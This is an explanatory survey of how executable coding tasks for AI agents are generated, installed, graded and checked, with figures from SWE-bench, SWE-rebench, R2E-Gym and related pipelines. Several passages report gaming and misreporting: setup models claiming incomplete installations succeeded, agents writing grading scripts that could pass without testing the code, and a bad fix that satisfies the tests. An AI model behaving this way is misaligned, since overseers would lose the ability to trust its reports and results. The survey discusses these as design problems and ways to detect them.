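# Automatic generation of executable coding tasks: methods, cost, validity, difficulty and realism

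## What an executable coding task contains and where the labour goes

An executable coding task is a programming problem that a machine can set and mark. It gives an AI agent (a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop) a real software project, a description of something to fix or add, and a place to run the code. Tests that the agent never saw then check whether its change works. Developers of language models use such tasks to measure and improve how well a model programs. Safety researchers use them to observe how an agent behaves as it works.

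The first collections took people hundreds of hours to build. Since 2025, automated pipelines have taken over much of the work. Collections have grown from 2,294 tasks in 2023 to 100,000 in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which extracted its tasks from six million proposed code changes.

### The parts of a task

In an invented example, a date library has a function, `parse_date`, that turns text such as "2024-03-15" into a date. The function checks the day against a table that lists 28 days for February in every year, so it rejects "2024-02-29" although 2024 was a leap year. A user reports the error. A maintainer adds a leap-year rule and, in the same change, a test that "2024-02-29" parses correctly.

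This episode supplies nearly everything a task needs. Software projects keep their code in a repository, which records each state of the code as a commit. The agent starts from the base commit, the state just before the maintainer's change. The user's report becomes the problem statement. The leap-year rule is the reference fix, which many papers call the gold patch, and the agent cannot see it. The library also has to run, so someone must install the right version of Python and of every package the library depends on. That installation is the execution environment. It is now usually a container image, which is a packaged file system that starts up in the same state on any machine.

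*SWE-World* (2026) represents a task as (R, b, d, U), for repository, base commit, description and unit tests. It omits the reference fix because grading an attempt does not require it. The task's maker needs the fix earlier, to show that at least one change passes the tests.

The tests themselves fall into two groups, according to their results before and after the reference fix:

| Test | At the base commit | With the reference fix | Kind |
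|---|---|---|---|
| "2024-02-29" gives 29 February 2024 | fails | passes | fail-to-pass |
| "2024-03-15" gives 15 March 2024 | passes | passes | pass-to-pass |
| "2024-13-01" raises an error | passes | passes | pass-to-pass |

The fail-to-pass test shows whether the requested repair works. The pass-to-pass tests catch new damage. For example, they would fail if an agent made the function accept 29 February by deleting its validity checks.

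### The acceptance rule

Let o(t, s) be 1 if test t passes on repository state s, and 0 if it fails. Let s₀ be the base commit with the hidden tests added, and s₁ the same state with the reference fix applied. Then the fail-to-pass tests F and the pass-to-pass tests P are

F = { t : o(t, s₀) = 0 and o(t, s₁) = 1 }

P = { t : o(t, s₀) = 1 and o(t, s₁) = 1 }

A candidate counts as a task only if F contains at least one test. A submission that leaves the repository in state s earns

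R(s) = 1 if o(t, s) = 1 for every t in F and P, and R(s) = 0 otherwise.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this rule, and later collections have largely kept it. In its version, a test that is missing from the log counts as failed, and tests that fail even with the reference fix are ignored. By definition, doing nothing earns 0 and the reference fix earns 1, so every task is unsolved at the start and has a solution. The rule guarantees little beyond that. For example, a submission that gave 29 days to *every* February would pass all three tests in the table.

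All-or-nothing grading remains standard, though it may not be the best rule. If the reward were instead the fraction of tests passed, an agent that changed nothing would get two thirds of it in the date example. On the median SWE-bench task, which has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, the same agent would get 98%. When Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, trained a model on the raw fraction, its performance collapsed early in the run. They did better than all-or-nothing grading with a scheme that gives more weight to tests few attempts pass (38.3% against 34.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that software developers checked by hand).

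### Training on the tasks

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. One widely used method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each attempt by how far its reward is from the group's average. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ, where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). If two of eight attempts at the date task pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success scores roughly +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This method uses a great many tasks and a lot of computing time. Reflection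 AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of more than 100 million attempts over four weeks, on a pool of nearly a million tasks from several domains, including software engineering.

Fine-tuning on successful trajectories is simpler. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: what the agent read, ran and edited. A strong model attempts the tasks, the developers keep the trajectories whose final code passes the tests, and a weaker model learns to imitate them. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used just 491 trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to raise an open model with 32 billion parameters from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified. For the much larger *Marathoner* (2026), a teacher model attempted 53,000 tasks with three different agent programs each, and 40,820 of the roughly 159,000 attempts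 passed. The rest went unused. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) analysed 20 trajectories manually and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed attempts were mistakes. The sample is small, but it suggests that rejecting a long attempt as a whole discards many correct steps.

Developers often use both methods, one after the other. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports fine-tuning on successes and then running more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Reflection AI followed the same order, with a short fine-tuning phase.

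### Building SWE-bench and SWE-Gym

SWE-bench began as a benchmark, not as a way to mass-produce tasks. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python repositories on GitHub. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and dropped candidates that would not install or had no fail-to-pass test. They also dropped candidates whose tests called functions introduced by the fix, since no solver could guess the names. That left 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the original pull requests.

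Scripts did most of this work, except for installation. John Yang, a co-author of the benchmark, later wrote in *Introducing SWE-smith* (2025) that the scraping took one week and the execution environments took ten weeks of trial and error.

Environments are hard to build because each task starts from its own commit, which may be several years old. The project's instructions list the packages to install, but the newest versions no longer work with the old code. Someone has to install the releases closest to the commit's date, and may then find that a system library is missing or that the old version of another package is no longer available online. By Yang's account, building the environment for one task this way takes 45 minutes at best. At that rate, 2,294 separate environments would take about 1,700 hours.

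Jimenez and colleagues built one environment for each release version of a repository. A separate environment for each task gave the best chance of a clean install but took laborious manual work, and a single environment based on the repository's latest version did not fit the older code. For each version, they took the most recent task, read the project's documentation and worked out the Python version, dependencies and installation command by hand.

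A year later, SWE-Gym used the same method to produce training data, and again there were plenty of bugs with known fixes but too little old code that would still run. Pan and colleagues extracted 64,689 candidates from 358 repositories. They built environments for 11 repositories and ended with 2,438 tasks, fewer than 4% of the candidates. Configuring and validating them took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 CPU core-hours, and the finished images filled 6 terabytes.

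### Four kinds of labour

These histories focus on installing the repository. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) calls installing many versions of a codebase "the most costly step" of the SWE-bench procedure. Three other kinds of work are easy to overlook, because for two of them volunteers had already done most of the work in SWE-bench for free.

Some of the labour goes into obtaining tests. SWE-bench takes them from the pull request, where the maintainer wrote them to check the fix. This takes no extra work, but it excludes every fix submitted without a test, and Zhao and colleagues observe that a large share of GitHub repositories lack comprehensive tests. In their pipeline, an agent writes new tests, runs them inside the container, and revises them based on the results.

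Then someone has to write the problem statement. SWE-bench uses the text of the issue, plus any comments that predate the first commit of the pull request, to exclude discussion of the solution. A pull request without an issue has only the maintainer's description, which was written after the fact and can give away the solution, as in "Add a leap-year rule to the month table". The statement also needs enough detail. If a hidden test calls a function that does not yet exist, the statement has to give the function's name, or the solver would have to guess it. Zhao and colleagues therefore show the agent that writes their statements both the pull request and the tests.

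The remaining work is checking the result. Running the reference fix against the tests is automatic, but deciding whether the tests check what the statement describes takes judgement. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each task independently, making about 5,100 reviews in total, and 500 tasks remained. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* acknowledges that even these had flaws. Reflection AI uses language models for much of this work, including one that tries to write incomplete or incorrect solutions that pass the tests.

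Reducing one kind of labour tends to increase another. A pipeline that accepts only human-written tests and issues has less to check but discards nearly all the candidates it finds. If a model writes the tests and statements, far more candidates survive, but they need more checking because nobody has ever relied on their tests.

### Task first or environment first

SWE-bench and SWE-Gym start from a task and then try to build an environment for it. For the date library, that means finding the leap-year fix in the commit history, checking out the commit before it and getting that version of the whole project to run.

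The reverse order is to build the environment first and then create tasks inside it. This relies on Yang's observation that dependencies and installation procedures change, but code written in 2021 is usually still there in 2025. A pipeline can therefore undo a fix in the current version instead of going back to the old commit. For example, the current version of a date library contains the leap-year rule and installs with current packages. The pipeline deletes the rule and runs the existing tests, and the test for 29 February now fails. The broken code becomes the starting state, and the original code becomes the reference fix. The same installation can be reused for hundreds of other bugs. Yang and colleagues made 50,000 tasks this way from 128 repositories, using one shared image per repository, whereas SWE-bench's later practice was to use one per task.

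Building tasks from artificial bugs has three drawbacks. Nobody ever reported the bug, so a language model has to write the report. Code that no test covers yields no tasks, because breaking it changes no test result. And unless the pipeline undoes a real past change, the bug is invented and may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. Task-first construction keeps the real bug and the user's own words, but requires more installation work.

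Several recent pipelines sit between the two. Zhao and colleagues build environments for at most ten pull requests per repository. They run each remaining pull request in the environment built for the one closest to it in number, and discard it if its tests fail there. Each repository yields 19 tasks on average. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes building environments for mined tasks and then using SWE-smith to make more tasks inside them. Reflection AI mines past changes and, separately, has one agent remove whole features from working repositories for another agent to rebuild.

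A pipeline has to get each repository running at least once, whatever order its steps follow. For SWE-smith, an agent installed the repositories, and a person then spent about seven minutes on each one, reading the agent's commands to find those that had worked.

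## Automatic installation of repositories

A setup agent is a language model that installs a repository by running commands in a container and reading the errors. Reported success rates range from below 20% to above 90%, and much of the difference comes from what counts as a success.

### Three tests of success

The most lenient test of an installation is whether its commands run without error. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) counts an environment as executable if its container image builds and runs. Such an environment can still be incomplete. For example, a project may silently skip some of its tests if an optional package is missing.

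A stricter criterion is that most of the project's existing tests pass. Yang and colleagues asked for more than 80% for SWE-smith. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ask for a majority in *RepoLaunch*, including the tests of core functions. An installation can meet this criterion and still be unusable for a particular task. In the date library, 95% of the tests might pass while the file that tests `parse_date` fails to load because of a missing package. The leap-year test then fails both with and without the reference fix, so the task can't be used.

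*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) uses the strictest test to compare setup agents. On tasks that people have already installed by hand, an automatic installation succeeds only if it produces exactly the same set of fail-to-pass tests as the manual one. New repositories have no manual installation to compare with, so the pipeline requires only that they have at least one fail-to-pass test.

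The success rate depends considerably on how success is checked. *SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built environments for 671 issues. By the pipeline's own check, the tests passed with the reference fix in 57.2% of cases, but a manual check confirmed a change from fail to pass in only 40.1%. *MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on 1,000 tasks in ten programming languages (49.0% against 38.4%). Some of the gap comes from pull requests that add tests that already pass without the fix, rather than from bad installations.

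### The agent's loop

In SWE-rebench V2, the agent starts in a container that already has the programming language and common tools installed. It first reads the project's instructions, its build files and the configuration of its continuous integration (the service that runs the tests after every change). This configuration often contains the exact commands the maintainers use. If the repository holds several projects, the agent must also find the right folder.

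Next the agent installs the dependencies and runs the tests. If the date library's tests crash because a time-zone package is missing, for example, the agent reads the error, installs the package and runs the tests again. It repeats this until the tests run or it reaches a limit, which is 60 steps on Linux for RepoLaunch. Badertdinov and colleagues report an average of about 25 turns per repository.

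The agent's tools affect how many environments it can build. RepoLaunch's agent can search the web for error messages, and it built 120 of 152 test environments with search and 109 without. Adding a file editor raised the number to 129, but RepoLaunch leaves the editor out because an agent that can edit the code might fix the bug that the task is about. SWE-rebench V2 lets the agent make edits by command but requires it to record each one as part of the installation.

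Once the tests run, the agent saves the commands that were necessary and successful, along with the command that runs the whole test suite. The pipeline then repeats the installation with these commands to confirm that it works. Languages such as C++ also need a command that recompiles the program, because otherwise the tests would run the old compiled version and a correct fix would appear to change nothing.

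Models sometimes report success when the installation is incomplete. RepoLaunch therefore has a second agent that checks the first agent's command history for evidence that the tests ran. Human reviewers examined 100 installations that had passed this check and found two incomplete.

### Log parsers and repeated runs

The acceptance rule requires a separate result for each test, but test programs print their results as text in many formats. A log parser is a short program that extracts each test's result from that text. For example, it would turn the line `test_parse.py::test_leap_day FAILED` into an entry recording that `test_leap_day` failed.

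In SWE-rebench V2, a language model writes the parser from the logs of a successful run. The pipeline then applies the parser to the repository's other tasks, and if it fails on some of them, the model rewrites it up to five times. Where possible, the agent makes the test program produce a structured report, such as an XML file, which is easier to read reliably than printed text. In Scala projects, for example, the order and names of tests in the printed text can vary between runs. Among RepoLaunch attempts that failed after the build stage, parsing was the largest cause of failure in every language, from 37% of failures for Rust to 64% for C#.

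SWE-Factory uses exit codes instead of parsers to determine whether a run passed. An exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends. It is zero if all tests passed and another number if anything went wrong. In all 2,085 logs that Guo, Wang and colleagues read, the exit code matched their judgement of whether the run had passed.

An exit code does not distinguish a crash from a failed test. Exit codes showed 778 changes from fail to pass, but in 60 of these the tests could not run at all before the fix. In one, the new test file imported `to_bool`, a function that only the fix added. Guo, Wang and colleagues recommend excluding such tasks, as SWE-bench did. Li and colleagues keep them, because in compiled languages a single missing function can prevent the whole project from compiling. An exit code also covers the whole run, so one unrelated failing test makes a valid task look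 broken.

Flaky tests pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code, perhaps because they depend on timing. If a flaky test happens to fail before the fix and pass afterwards, it looks like a fail-to-pass test. To filter these out, Badertdinov and colleagues ran each candidate task three times and kept it only if every test result stayed the same. This reduced the set from 33,049 tasks to 32,079. Three runs catch most very flaky tests but often miss less flaky ones. A test that fails at random in 10% of runs gives the same result three times with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73.

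### Fixed steps against an interactive agent

Badertdinov and colleagues compared setup methods on 103 tasks in ten languages, each from a different repository. The simplest method is a fixed pipeline in which a language model reads a shortlist of files, writes the installation and test commands, and revises them from the error logs. The alternative is an interactive agent that chooses each command after seeing the result of the previous one. Each method had ten attempts at every task. The table gives the share of tasks in which at least one attempt matched the manual setup exactly.

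| Method | Model size (parameters) | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 480 billion | 12.1% | 14.2% | 15.7% |
| Interactive agent | 30 billion | 17.4% | 30.5% | 46.1% |
| Interactive agent, best setting | 480 billion | 27.1% | 44.4% | 62.7% |

The small model working interactively did better than the large one in the fixed pipeline, probably because the details of an installation become apparent only when something fails. Even among projects that seem to need a single standard command, Li and colleagues found that about a third produced build or test errors.

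Further attempts help the agent much more than the pipeline, though less than they would if all repositories were equally hard. If every attempt had a 27.1% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed on 1 − 0.729¹⁰, or 96%, of tasks. The agent actually succeeded on 62.7%, so some repositories install easily, while more than a third failed all ten times.

More than half the tasks (55) are in Python and only two are in C++, so the comparison provides little evidence about individual languages. The ten-attempt figure counts a success if any attempt matches the manual setup. A pipeline working on a new repository has no manual setup to compare against, so it would have to choose the best attempt by other signs, such as how many tests run.

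### Why about 20% of repositories succeed

In the full run, Badertdinov and colleagues gave the agent one attempt at each of 21,692 repositories to save on computing costs. Only 4,006 of them (18%) yielded at least one task with a fail-to-pass test.

This is close to what one would expect from the comparison. The same model had succeeded at the first attempt on 20% to 27% of tasks, and those came from repositories that people had already managed to install. The full run also tried each repository only in the state belonging to its most recent task, and another commit or compiler version might have worked. Some of the remaining repositories may have installed correctly but had no change that any test could detect.

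RepoLaunch achieved a much higher rate, building 2,698 of 3,320 candidates from GitHub (81%) in six language groups. It used a stronger model, GPT-5, made a separate environment for each candidate, and made further attempts if the checking agent rejected the first. It also drew only on popular repositories and accepted a build if most tests passed. These differences all favour RepoLaunch, but the published figures do not show how much each contributes.

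### How other systems divide the work

SWE-Factory splits the job among four agents. The first collects information from the repository, the second writes a Dockerfile (the list of commands that build a container image), and the third writes the test script. The fourth runs the tests with the reference fix applied and, if they fail, tells the others what to change. The system also stores every working environment and uses it as a model for later tasks from the same repository.

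MEnvAgent, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, takes reuse further by looking for an existing environment built for the same version of the project, or else a slightly newer one. It runs the tests there and adds whatever is missing. The tests passed on 59.0% of a set of Python tasks with reuse and 40.5% without it. Most version conflicts are already resolved in an existing environment, so the agent has fewer chances to make mistakes.

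Zhao and colleagues use one agent that works freely inside a container. A language model then turns the agent's commands into a Dockerfile. RepoLaunch has also supplied training data for a large commercial model. *GLM-5* (2026), by the GLM-5 Team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes using RepoLaunch to build more than 10,000 environments in nine languages.

Developers have tested these systems on different tasks and by different standards, so the rates below are not a ranking.

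| System | Tested on | Meaning of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Factory | 671 issues, 12 repositories | tests fail before the fix and pass after it | 40.1% |
| MEnvAgent | 1,000 tasks, 200 repositories | tests fail before the fix and pass after it | 38.4% |
| RepoLaunch with GPT-5 | 152 tasks from checked benchmarks | recovers the known fail-to-pass tests | 64% |
| RepoLaunch with Claude Sonnet 5 | the same 152 tasks | recovers the known fail-to-pass tests | 84% |
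| EnvAgent | 54 repositories | image builds and runs | 81% |

The choice of tasks alone makes a large difference to the success rate. SWE-Factory succeeded on 29.8% of MEnvAgent's 1,000 tasks, even though it used newer models than in its own evaluation. The model also matters, as the two RepoLaunch rows show, and so does the structure around the model. With Claude Sonnet 5, RepoLaunch recovered the fail-to-pass tests of 127 of the 152 tasks, while a general coding agent recovered those of only 80.

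EnvAgent's evaluation also compares this specialised system with general coding agents. EnvAgent built an average of 43.5 of 54 environments across four language models, while Codex and Claude Code built 23.5 with the same models. The comparison was uneven, however, because the general agents received a short request to write a Dockerfile and spent between 23 and 84 seconds per repository on average, while EnvAgent spent 12 to 43 minutes repeatedly building and repairing the image. The result therefore supports building and repairing over writing a Dockerfile once, but it does not show that a general agent would fail with the same time and instructions. Cheng and colleagues also chose older, cheaper models so that a strong model would not hide the effect of their design.

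### Recurring failures

Li and colleagues sorted RepoLaunch's failed builds by cause, using a language model to assign most of the labels. Lack of time or memory was the most common cause for C and C++ (61% of failures) and for Go (37%). They had limited each command to 30 minutes and expect most of these builds to succeed with more resources. For JavaScript and TypeScript, the most common cause was that the agent could not work out how to run the tests (33%). For Java, it was compilation problems (22%). In 10% to 21% of failures, depending on the language, the code itself was broken at the commit being built.

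Other failures come from the agent's choices. Badertdinov and colleagues list incompatible compiler versions, missing system libraries, using the wrong folder in a repository with several projects, and stopping when an installation only looks complete. Retrying can correct many of these mistakes.

Software that needs several services is harder to install automatically. The tests of a booking website, for example, may require a database, a message queue and a payment service running at once. SWE-rebench V2 and EnvAgent both package each project as a single container. An agent can sometimes install a database inside it, but some tests need to start further containers. Li and colleagues describe a required database or Docker server as the most difficult case for a single container. This case accounts for up to 10% of failed builds, depending on the language.

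A private registry is a package server that only a company's own staff can use. If a project depends on one, the setup agent lacks the password, and retrying will not help. SWE-rebench V2 instructs the agent to stop in this case and leave a short note. Tests that call an outside service with a paid or personal key pose the same problem and account for up to 5% of RepoLaunch's failed builds.

### Which repositories disappear

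Researchers filter repositories before trying to install them. For widely used languages, Badertdinov and colleagues accept only repositories with at least 25 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and 15 closed issues, which keeps about 20% of repositories but 80% of the candidate tasks. RepoLaunch and MEnvAgent require more than 1,000 stars, in MEnvAgent's case partly to avoid faulty code. Zhao and colleagues have a language model read each project's description to exclude tutorials and software that needs a graphics processor. As a result, few obscure projects reach the setup agent.

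Failed installation then removes more candidates, but the evidence conflicts on whether large projects fail most often. Guo, Wu and colleagues found that installation succeeds less often for larger repositories, which they attribute to complicated dependencies and long builds. Li and colleagues found the highest success among the smallest and the largest repositories, and suggest that the large ones do well because they have better documentation. The two groups' results are not directly comparable because MEnvAgent's figure also depends on finding a fail-to-pass test.

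Results by language are also inconsistent. Java was SWE-Factory's weakest language, at 28.5% with its best model, while RepoLaunch built 78% of its Java candidates and only 72% of those in Rust and Go. Which languages lose the most candidates seems to depend on the agent and its time limits.

SWE-rebench V2 installs each repository for its most recent task and reuses that setup for earlier ones. The earlier tasks fail if the project has changed its dependencies in between. Building up to ten environments per repository, as Zhao and colleagues do, reduces these failures.

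The clearest gap is software that cannot run by itself. A library like the date parser needs only its own code and a few public packages, so it passes every stage. A company's internal system may need a private registry, several databases and outside services, and most such systems are not on public GitHub. The resulting collections probably contain too many libraries and command-line tools, and too little of the business software that many programmers work on.

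## Making tasks from past commits and pull requests

Once a repository runs, a pipeline can create tasks from the project's history, a method called commit mining. The pipeline picks a past change that fixed or added something, returns the code to its state before the change, and uses the change as the reference fix. The change may be a single commit or a pull request, which can group several commits and often names the issue it resolves.

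Some pipelines accept only changes for which people wrote both a problem statement and tests. Others have a language model write the statement, the tests or both. Running the tests before and after the fix exposes many bad tests, but bad problem statements are harder to find because they can't be executed.

### Human issues and human tests

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) applied the SWE-bench method to Python projects without installing anything by hand. They started with about 450,000 pull requests that had linked issues, from more than 30,000 repositories. They kept a pull request only if maintainers had merged it, it linked to exactly one issue, and it changed between 1 and 15 files, including both tests and other code. The issue had to be resolved and have a description longer than ten characters. About 153,400 candidates remained.

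The pipeline turns edits to test files into the hidden tests and all other edits into the reference fix. It then applies the SWE-bench acceptance rule to these tests, but it rejects a task if any test fails even with the reference fix, while SWE-bench ignores such tests. It accepted 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, or 14% of the candidates. Much of the loss came from installation, which worked for at least one task in only 31% of repositories.

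SWE-rebench V2 extends the method to 20 languages. It also runs each project's whole test suite, so its pass-to-pass tests can catch damage in parts of the project that the pull request never touched. Badertdinov and colleagues report how many pull requests were left after each stage:

| Stage | Pull requests left | Share of previous stage | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 29,511,758 | | 145,306 |
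| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 29.1% | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9.4% | 50,797 |
| Repository filters | 583,809 | 72.5% | 21,692 |
| Runs, with a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7.1% | 4,006 |
| Clear issue text | 33,049 | 79.9% | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97.1% | 3,617 |

About one pull request in 920 becomes a task. The first filter removes pull requests without tests, because the pipeline would have no way to grade a solution. It identifies test files by name, which works less well in languages that allow tests inside ordinary source files. In those languages, a test can end up in the reference fix when the pipeline separates tests from the fix. A later step labels the tasks where this happens.

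The second filter removes pull requests whose title and description do not mention resolving an issue. This removes more than 90% of the changes that have tests. Many of them might make good tasks, because they lack only a problem statement.

Requiring minimum numbers of stars and closed issues removes more than half of the repositories but only about a quarter of the candidates.

The pipeline loses the largest proportion of candidates when it tries to run the code. Most of this loss probably comes from repositories that failed to produce a single task. The 21,692 repositories held an average of 27 candidates each. If the 4,006 that produced tasks were typical, they held about 108,000 candidates, and the failed repositories account for some 476,000 of the 542,000 lost at this stage. About 62% of candidates in the successful repositories would then have failed too, for example because the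 installation did not suit older commits. That failure rate may be higher, since repositories with many candidates have more chances to produce a task, and the successful ones may therefore have held more candidates than average.

The last two filters are milder. The first keeps a task only if three language models all rate its issue clear enough to work from. The second discards tasks whose test results vary between runs.

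In the final tasks, the median reference fix changes 3 files and 34 lines, though one in ten changes 181 lines or more.

V2 keeps the user's issue and adds a list, written by a language model, of the new or changed functions and classes that the tests call, with their signatures and a short description of each. The list gives the solver any new names that the tests require, so V2 can use a kind of task that SWE-bench dropped.

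### R2E-Gym: tasks from commits without issues

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes tasks from commits without needing an issue, a pull request or existing tests. Suppose the date library's maintainer had corrected the leap-year error in a commit with the message "Fix leap years", and nobody had reported the error or written a test. Unlike SWE-rebench, R2E-Gym could use that commit.

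The method starts with Python repositories that have many commits and uses rules to select small code changes. A commit may change at most five non-test files, with at most 100 edited lines and 2,000 characters of changes in total. It may delete at most one function or class, and add or edit at most three of each. A language model then filters the commits that pass these rules.

Installation was partly manual. Jain and colleagues looked for combinations of package versions that might work together and wrote scripts that tried each one until a build succeeded. This limited how many repositories they could cover.

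If the commit includes tests, the pipeline runs them on the code from before and after the commit to find the fail-to-pass tests. If it has none, a language model is given the reference fix and writes some. Having the fix makes it much easier to write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, but the model may also copy incidental features of the fix into the test. For example, if the fix changed the wording of an error message, a test might require those exact words. The pipeline would accept that test because it fails before the fix and passes after it.

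The problem statement comes last, through back-translation, which means generating an input from a known output. The known output here is the code change, and a language model has to write a report that the change would resolve. Jain and colleagues found that models often wrote vague, generic statements when they saw only the code change. Human bug reports, by contrast, often include a failing example and its error. They therefore gave the model the following material:

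- the commit message and the code change
- the test functions that show the bug
- the test results before and after the commit, with the failed assertions
- some example issues

For the date library, a model given only the code change might write "Some dates are not handled correctly". If it also has the failing test, it can write that `parse_date("2024-02-29")` raises an error and should return 29 February 2024. Its instructions are to give the input, the actual result and the expected result, to include a short piece of code, and to leave out the solution and the names of the tests.

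R2E-Gym therefore uses execution both to confirm that the tests distinguish the old code from the new and to give the statement writer concrete facts about the failure. But it doesn't check the finished statement in the same way, and the published examples show what can go wrong. In one, about an image library's thumbnail method, the generated title explains that the method calls `load()` before `draft()`, which causes `draft()` to fail. This tells the solver the cause of the bug and leaves little to do but change the order of the calls. Another statement begins by saying that the error occurs after merging branch "0.18", a detail from the project's history that a user would be unlikely to mention.

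Jain and colleagues also reduce each reference fix to its necessary parts by removing pieces one at a time and checking that the tests still pass. The smaller fix leaves out stylistic changes and shows more precisely which code an agent needs to find.

The method produced 8,135 tasks, more than 2.5 times as many as the same approach would have produced from GitHub issues. Excluding repositories that also appear in SWE-bench left 4,578 tasks from ten repositories.

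### Agents that write tests: Scale-SWE and OpenSWE

Scale-SWE, Zhao and colleagues' collection of 100,000 tasks, applies similar ideas to pull requests. A language model filtered six million merged pull requests, removing those that changed only documentation, comments, formatting, single constants or automatically generated files, which left about a million. Pull requests with empty descriptions could stay.

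The pipeline uses the developers' fail-to-pass tests if there are any. Otherwise an agent reads the change and writes two to ten tests, more for complicated changes. It runs them on the fixed code, where all must pass, and then on the previous commit, where all must fail. The agent has to rewrite any test that passes on the old code, because that test does not reproduce the bug.

The agent must also rewrite any test that crashes on the old code because it imports something that does not exist yet. Zhao and colleagues forbid the agent to call new functions directly, so in the date library it would have to test `parse_date` rather than a helper function that the fix added. This rule covers function names, but the agent can still copy other incidental details, such as the wording of an error message.

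A second agent writes the statement in the style of a user who has just run into the bug. It sees the change and the fail-to-pass tests, and it must provide a short script that triggers the bug. It may mention file paths and internal function names only if the pull request's description already does. It then rereads its draft for hints about the solution.

One questionable instruction has the agent "hallucinate the likely error message" from the code change if the description is vague or missing. The agent could run its script in its working copy of the project to see the real message, but no step in its instructions requires this. A wrong message could send a solver looking for an error that never occurs. Such faults may be uncommon, since four doctoral students judged 94 of 100 sampled tasks valid.

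OpenSWE keeps the human-written issue and gives an agent more control over the tests. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, started with about 572,000 Python pull requests and built 45,320 tasks from 12,800 repositories. Each pull request had to have a linked issue with some text and change code other than tests, but it did not have to include tests, as SWE-rebench requires.

The agent looks for existing tests related to the issue and writes new ones for cases they don't cover. It then writes a script that runs the tests and reports success or failure through an exit code. The script must report failure on the old code and success with the reference fix.

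An agent that writes its own grading script could satisfy this check without testing the code. The check would catch a script that always reported success, because the script would accept the old code too. But a script that searched the source for a line from the reference fix would give the right answer on both the old and the fixed code, and would then reject every solution worded differently. Fu and colleagues therefore use another agent to check the script and its logs for fixed exit codes and other shortcuts.

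### Answers in the problem statement

A problem statement with too much information can let a solver copy the answer instead of working it out. The task still passes every execution check because the tests and the reference fix are sound, but it measures less programming ability than it appears to.

The risk is highest when whoever writes the problem statement has seen the solution. This applies to more than 120,000 extra tasks that Badertdinov and colleagues released alongside the main V2 collection. They took pull requests without linked issues, which the second filter had removed, from the repositories that already worked. They reused the installation commands and the developers' tests, so only the problem statements were missing. A language model wrote these from each pull request's description and code change.

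The model's instructions forbid file names, function names, code and descriptions of algorithms. But the template has a section on the root cause and another headed "Fix / Expected Behavior", so hints are likely. For the date library, the root cause section might read "The calendar data does not account for leap years", which follows the rules but would still hint at where to look.

To measure the problem, Badertdinov and colleagues generated statements for 509 pull requests from SWE-bench Pro, which already has a statement for each one. A language model compared each new statement with the existing one and looked for additional implementation details. It found them in 117 statements (23.0%), including 12 (2.4% of the total) that gave the solution explicitly. At the same rates, about 28,000 of the 120,000 extra tasks would leak some detail, including about 2,800 that would give the solution.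 Badertdinov and colleagues filter out suspicious statements but still describe the extra tasks as a lower-confidence resource.

The 23.0% may understate the leakage relative to an ordinary bug report, because SWE-bench Pro's statements come with added lists of requirements and interfaces, and a detail that appears in both versions counts as clean. The existing statements are also an imperfect standard. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that an automated audit flagged 387 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for revision, which included aligning instructions with the tests. The comparison looks only for excess detail, but the V2 statements may also omit something the tests require, because the model that writes them does not receive the tests as a separate input, unlike the writers for R2E-Gym and Scale-SWE.

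Issues written by people can also contain the answer. Fu and colleagues show one that names both the file to edit and the text to replace. Users who understand a bug often suggest a fix, which helps the maintainers but gives away the solution when the issue becomes a task. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) uses an agent to replace such hints with "[HIDDEN]" and leave the rest of the issue unchanged.

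### Pull requests that bundle unrelated work

Some tasks have the opposite fault, in that their tests check work not described in the task statement. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. With a = 17², n = 5 and p = 17, x = 0 is a solution because both remainders are 0. A user reported that the function left it out.

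The pull request that added the missing solution also resolved two other issues with the same function and extended the function to non-prime values of p. SWE-bench took the tests from the whole pull request but the problem statement from only one issue. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the described fix but failed the tests for the other two issues.

Running the tests cannot reveal this mismatch. The tests for all three issues fail before the pull request and pass after it, so they all count as fail-to-pass tests. The reference fix scores 1, but an agent that does exactly what the statement describes scores 0, so training would treat its correct work as a failure.

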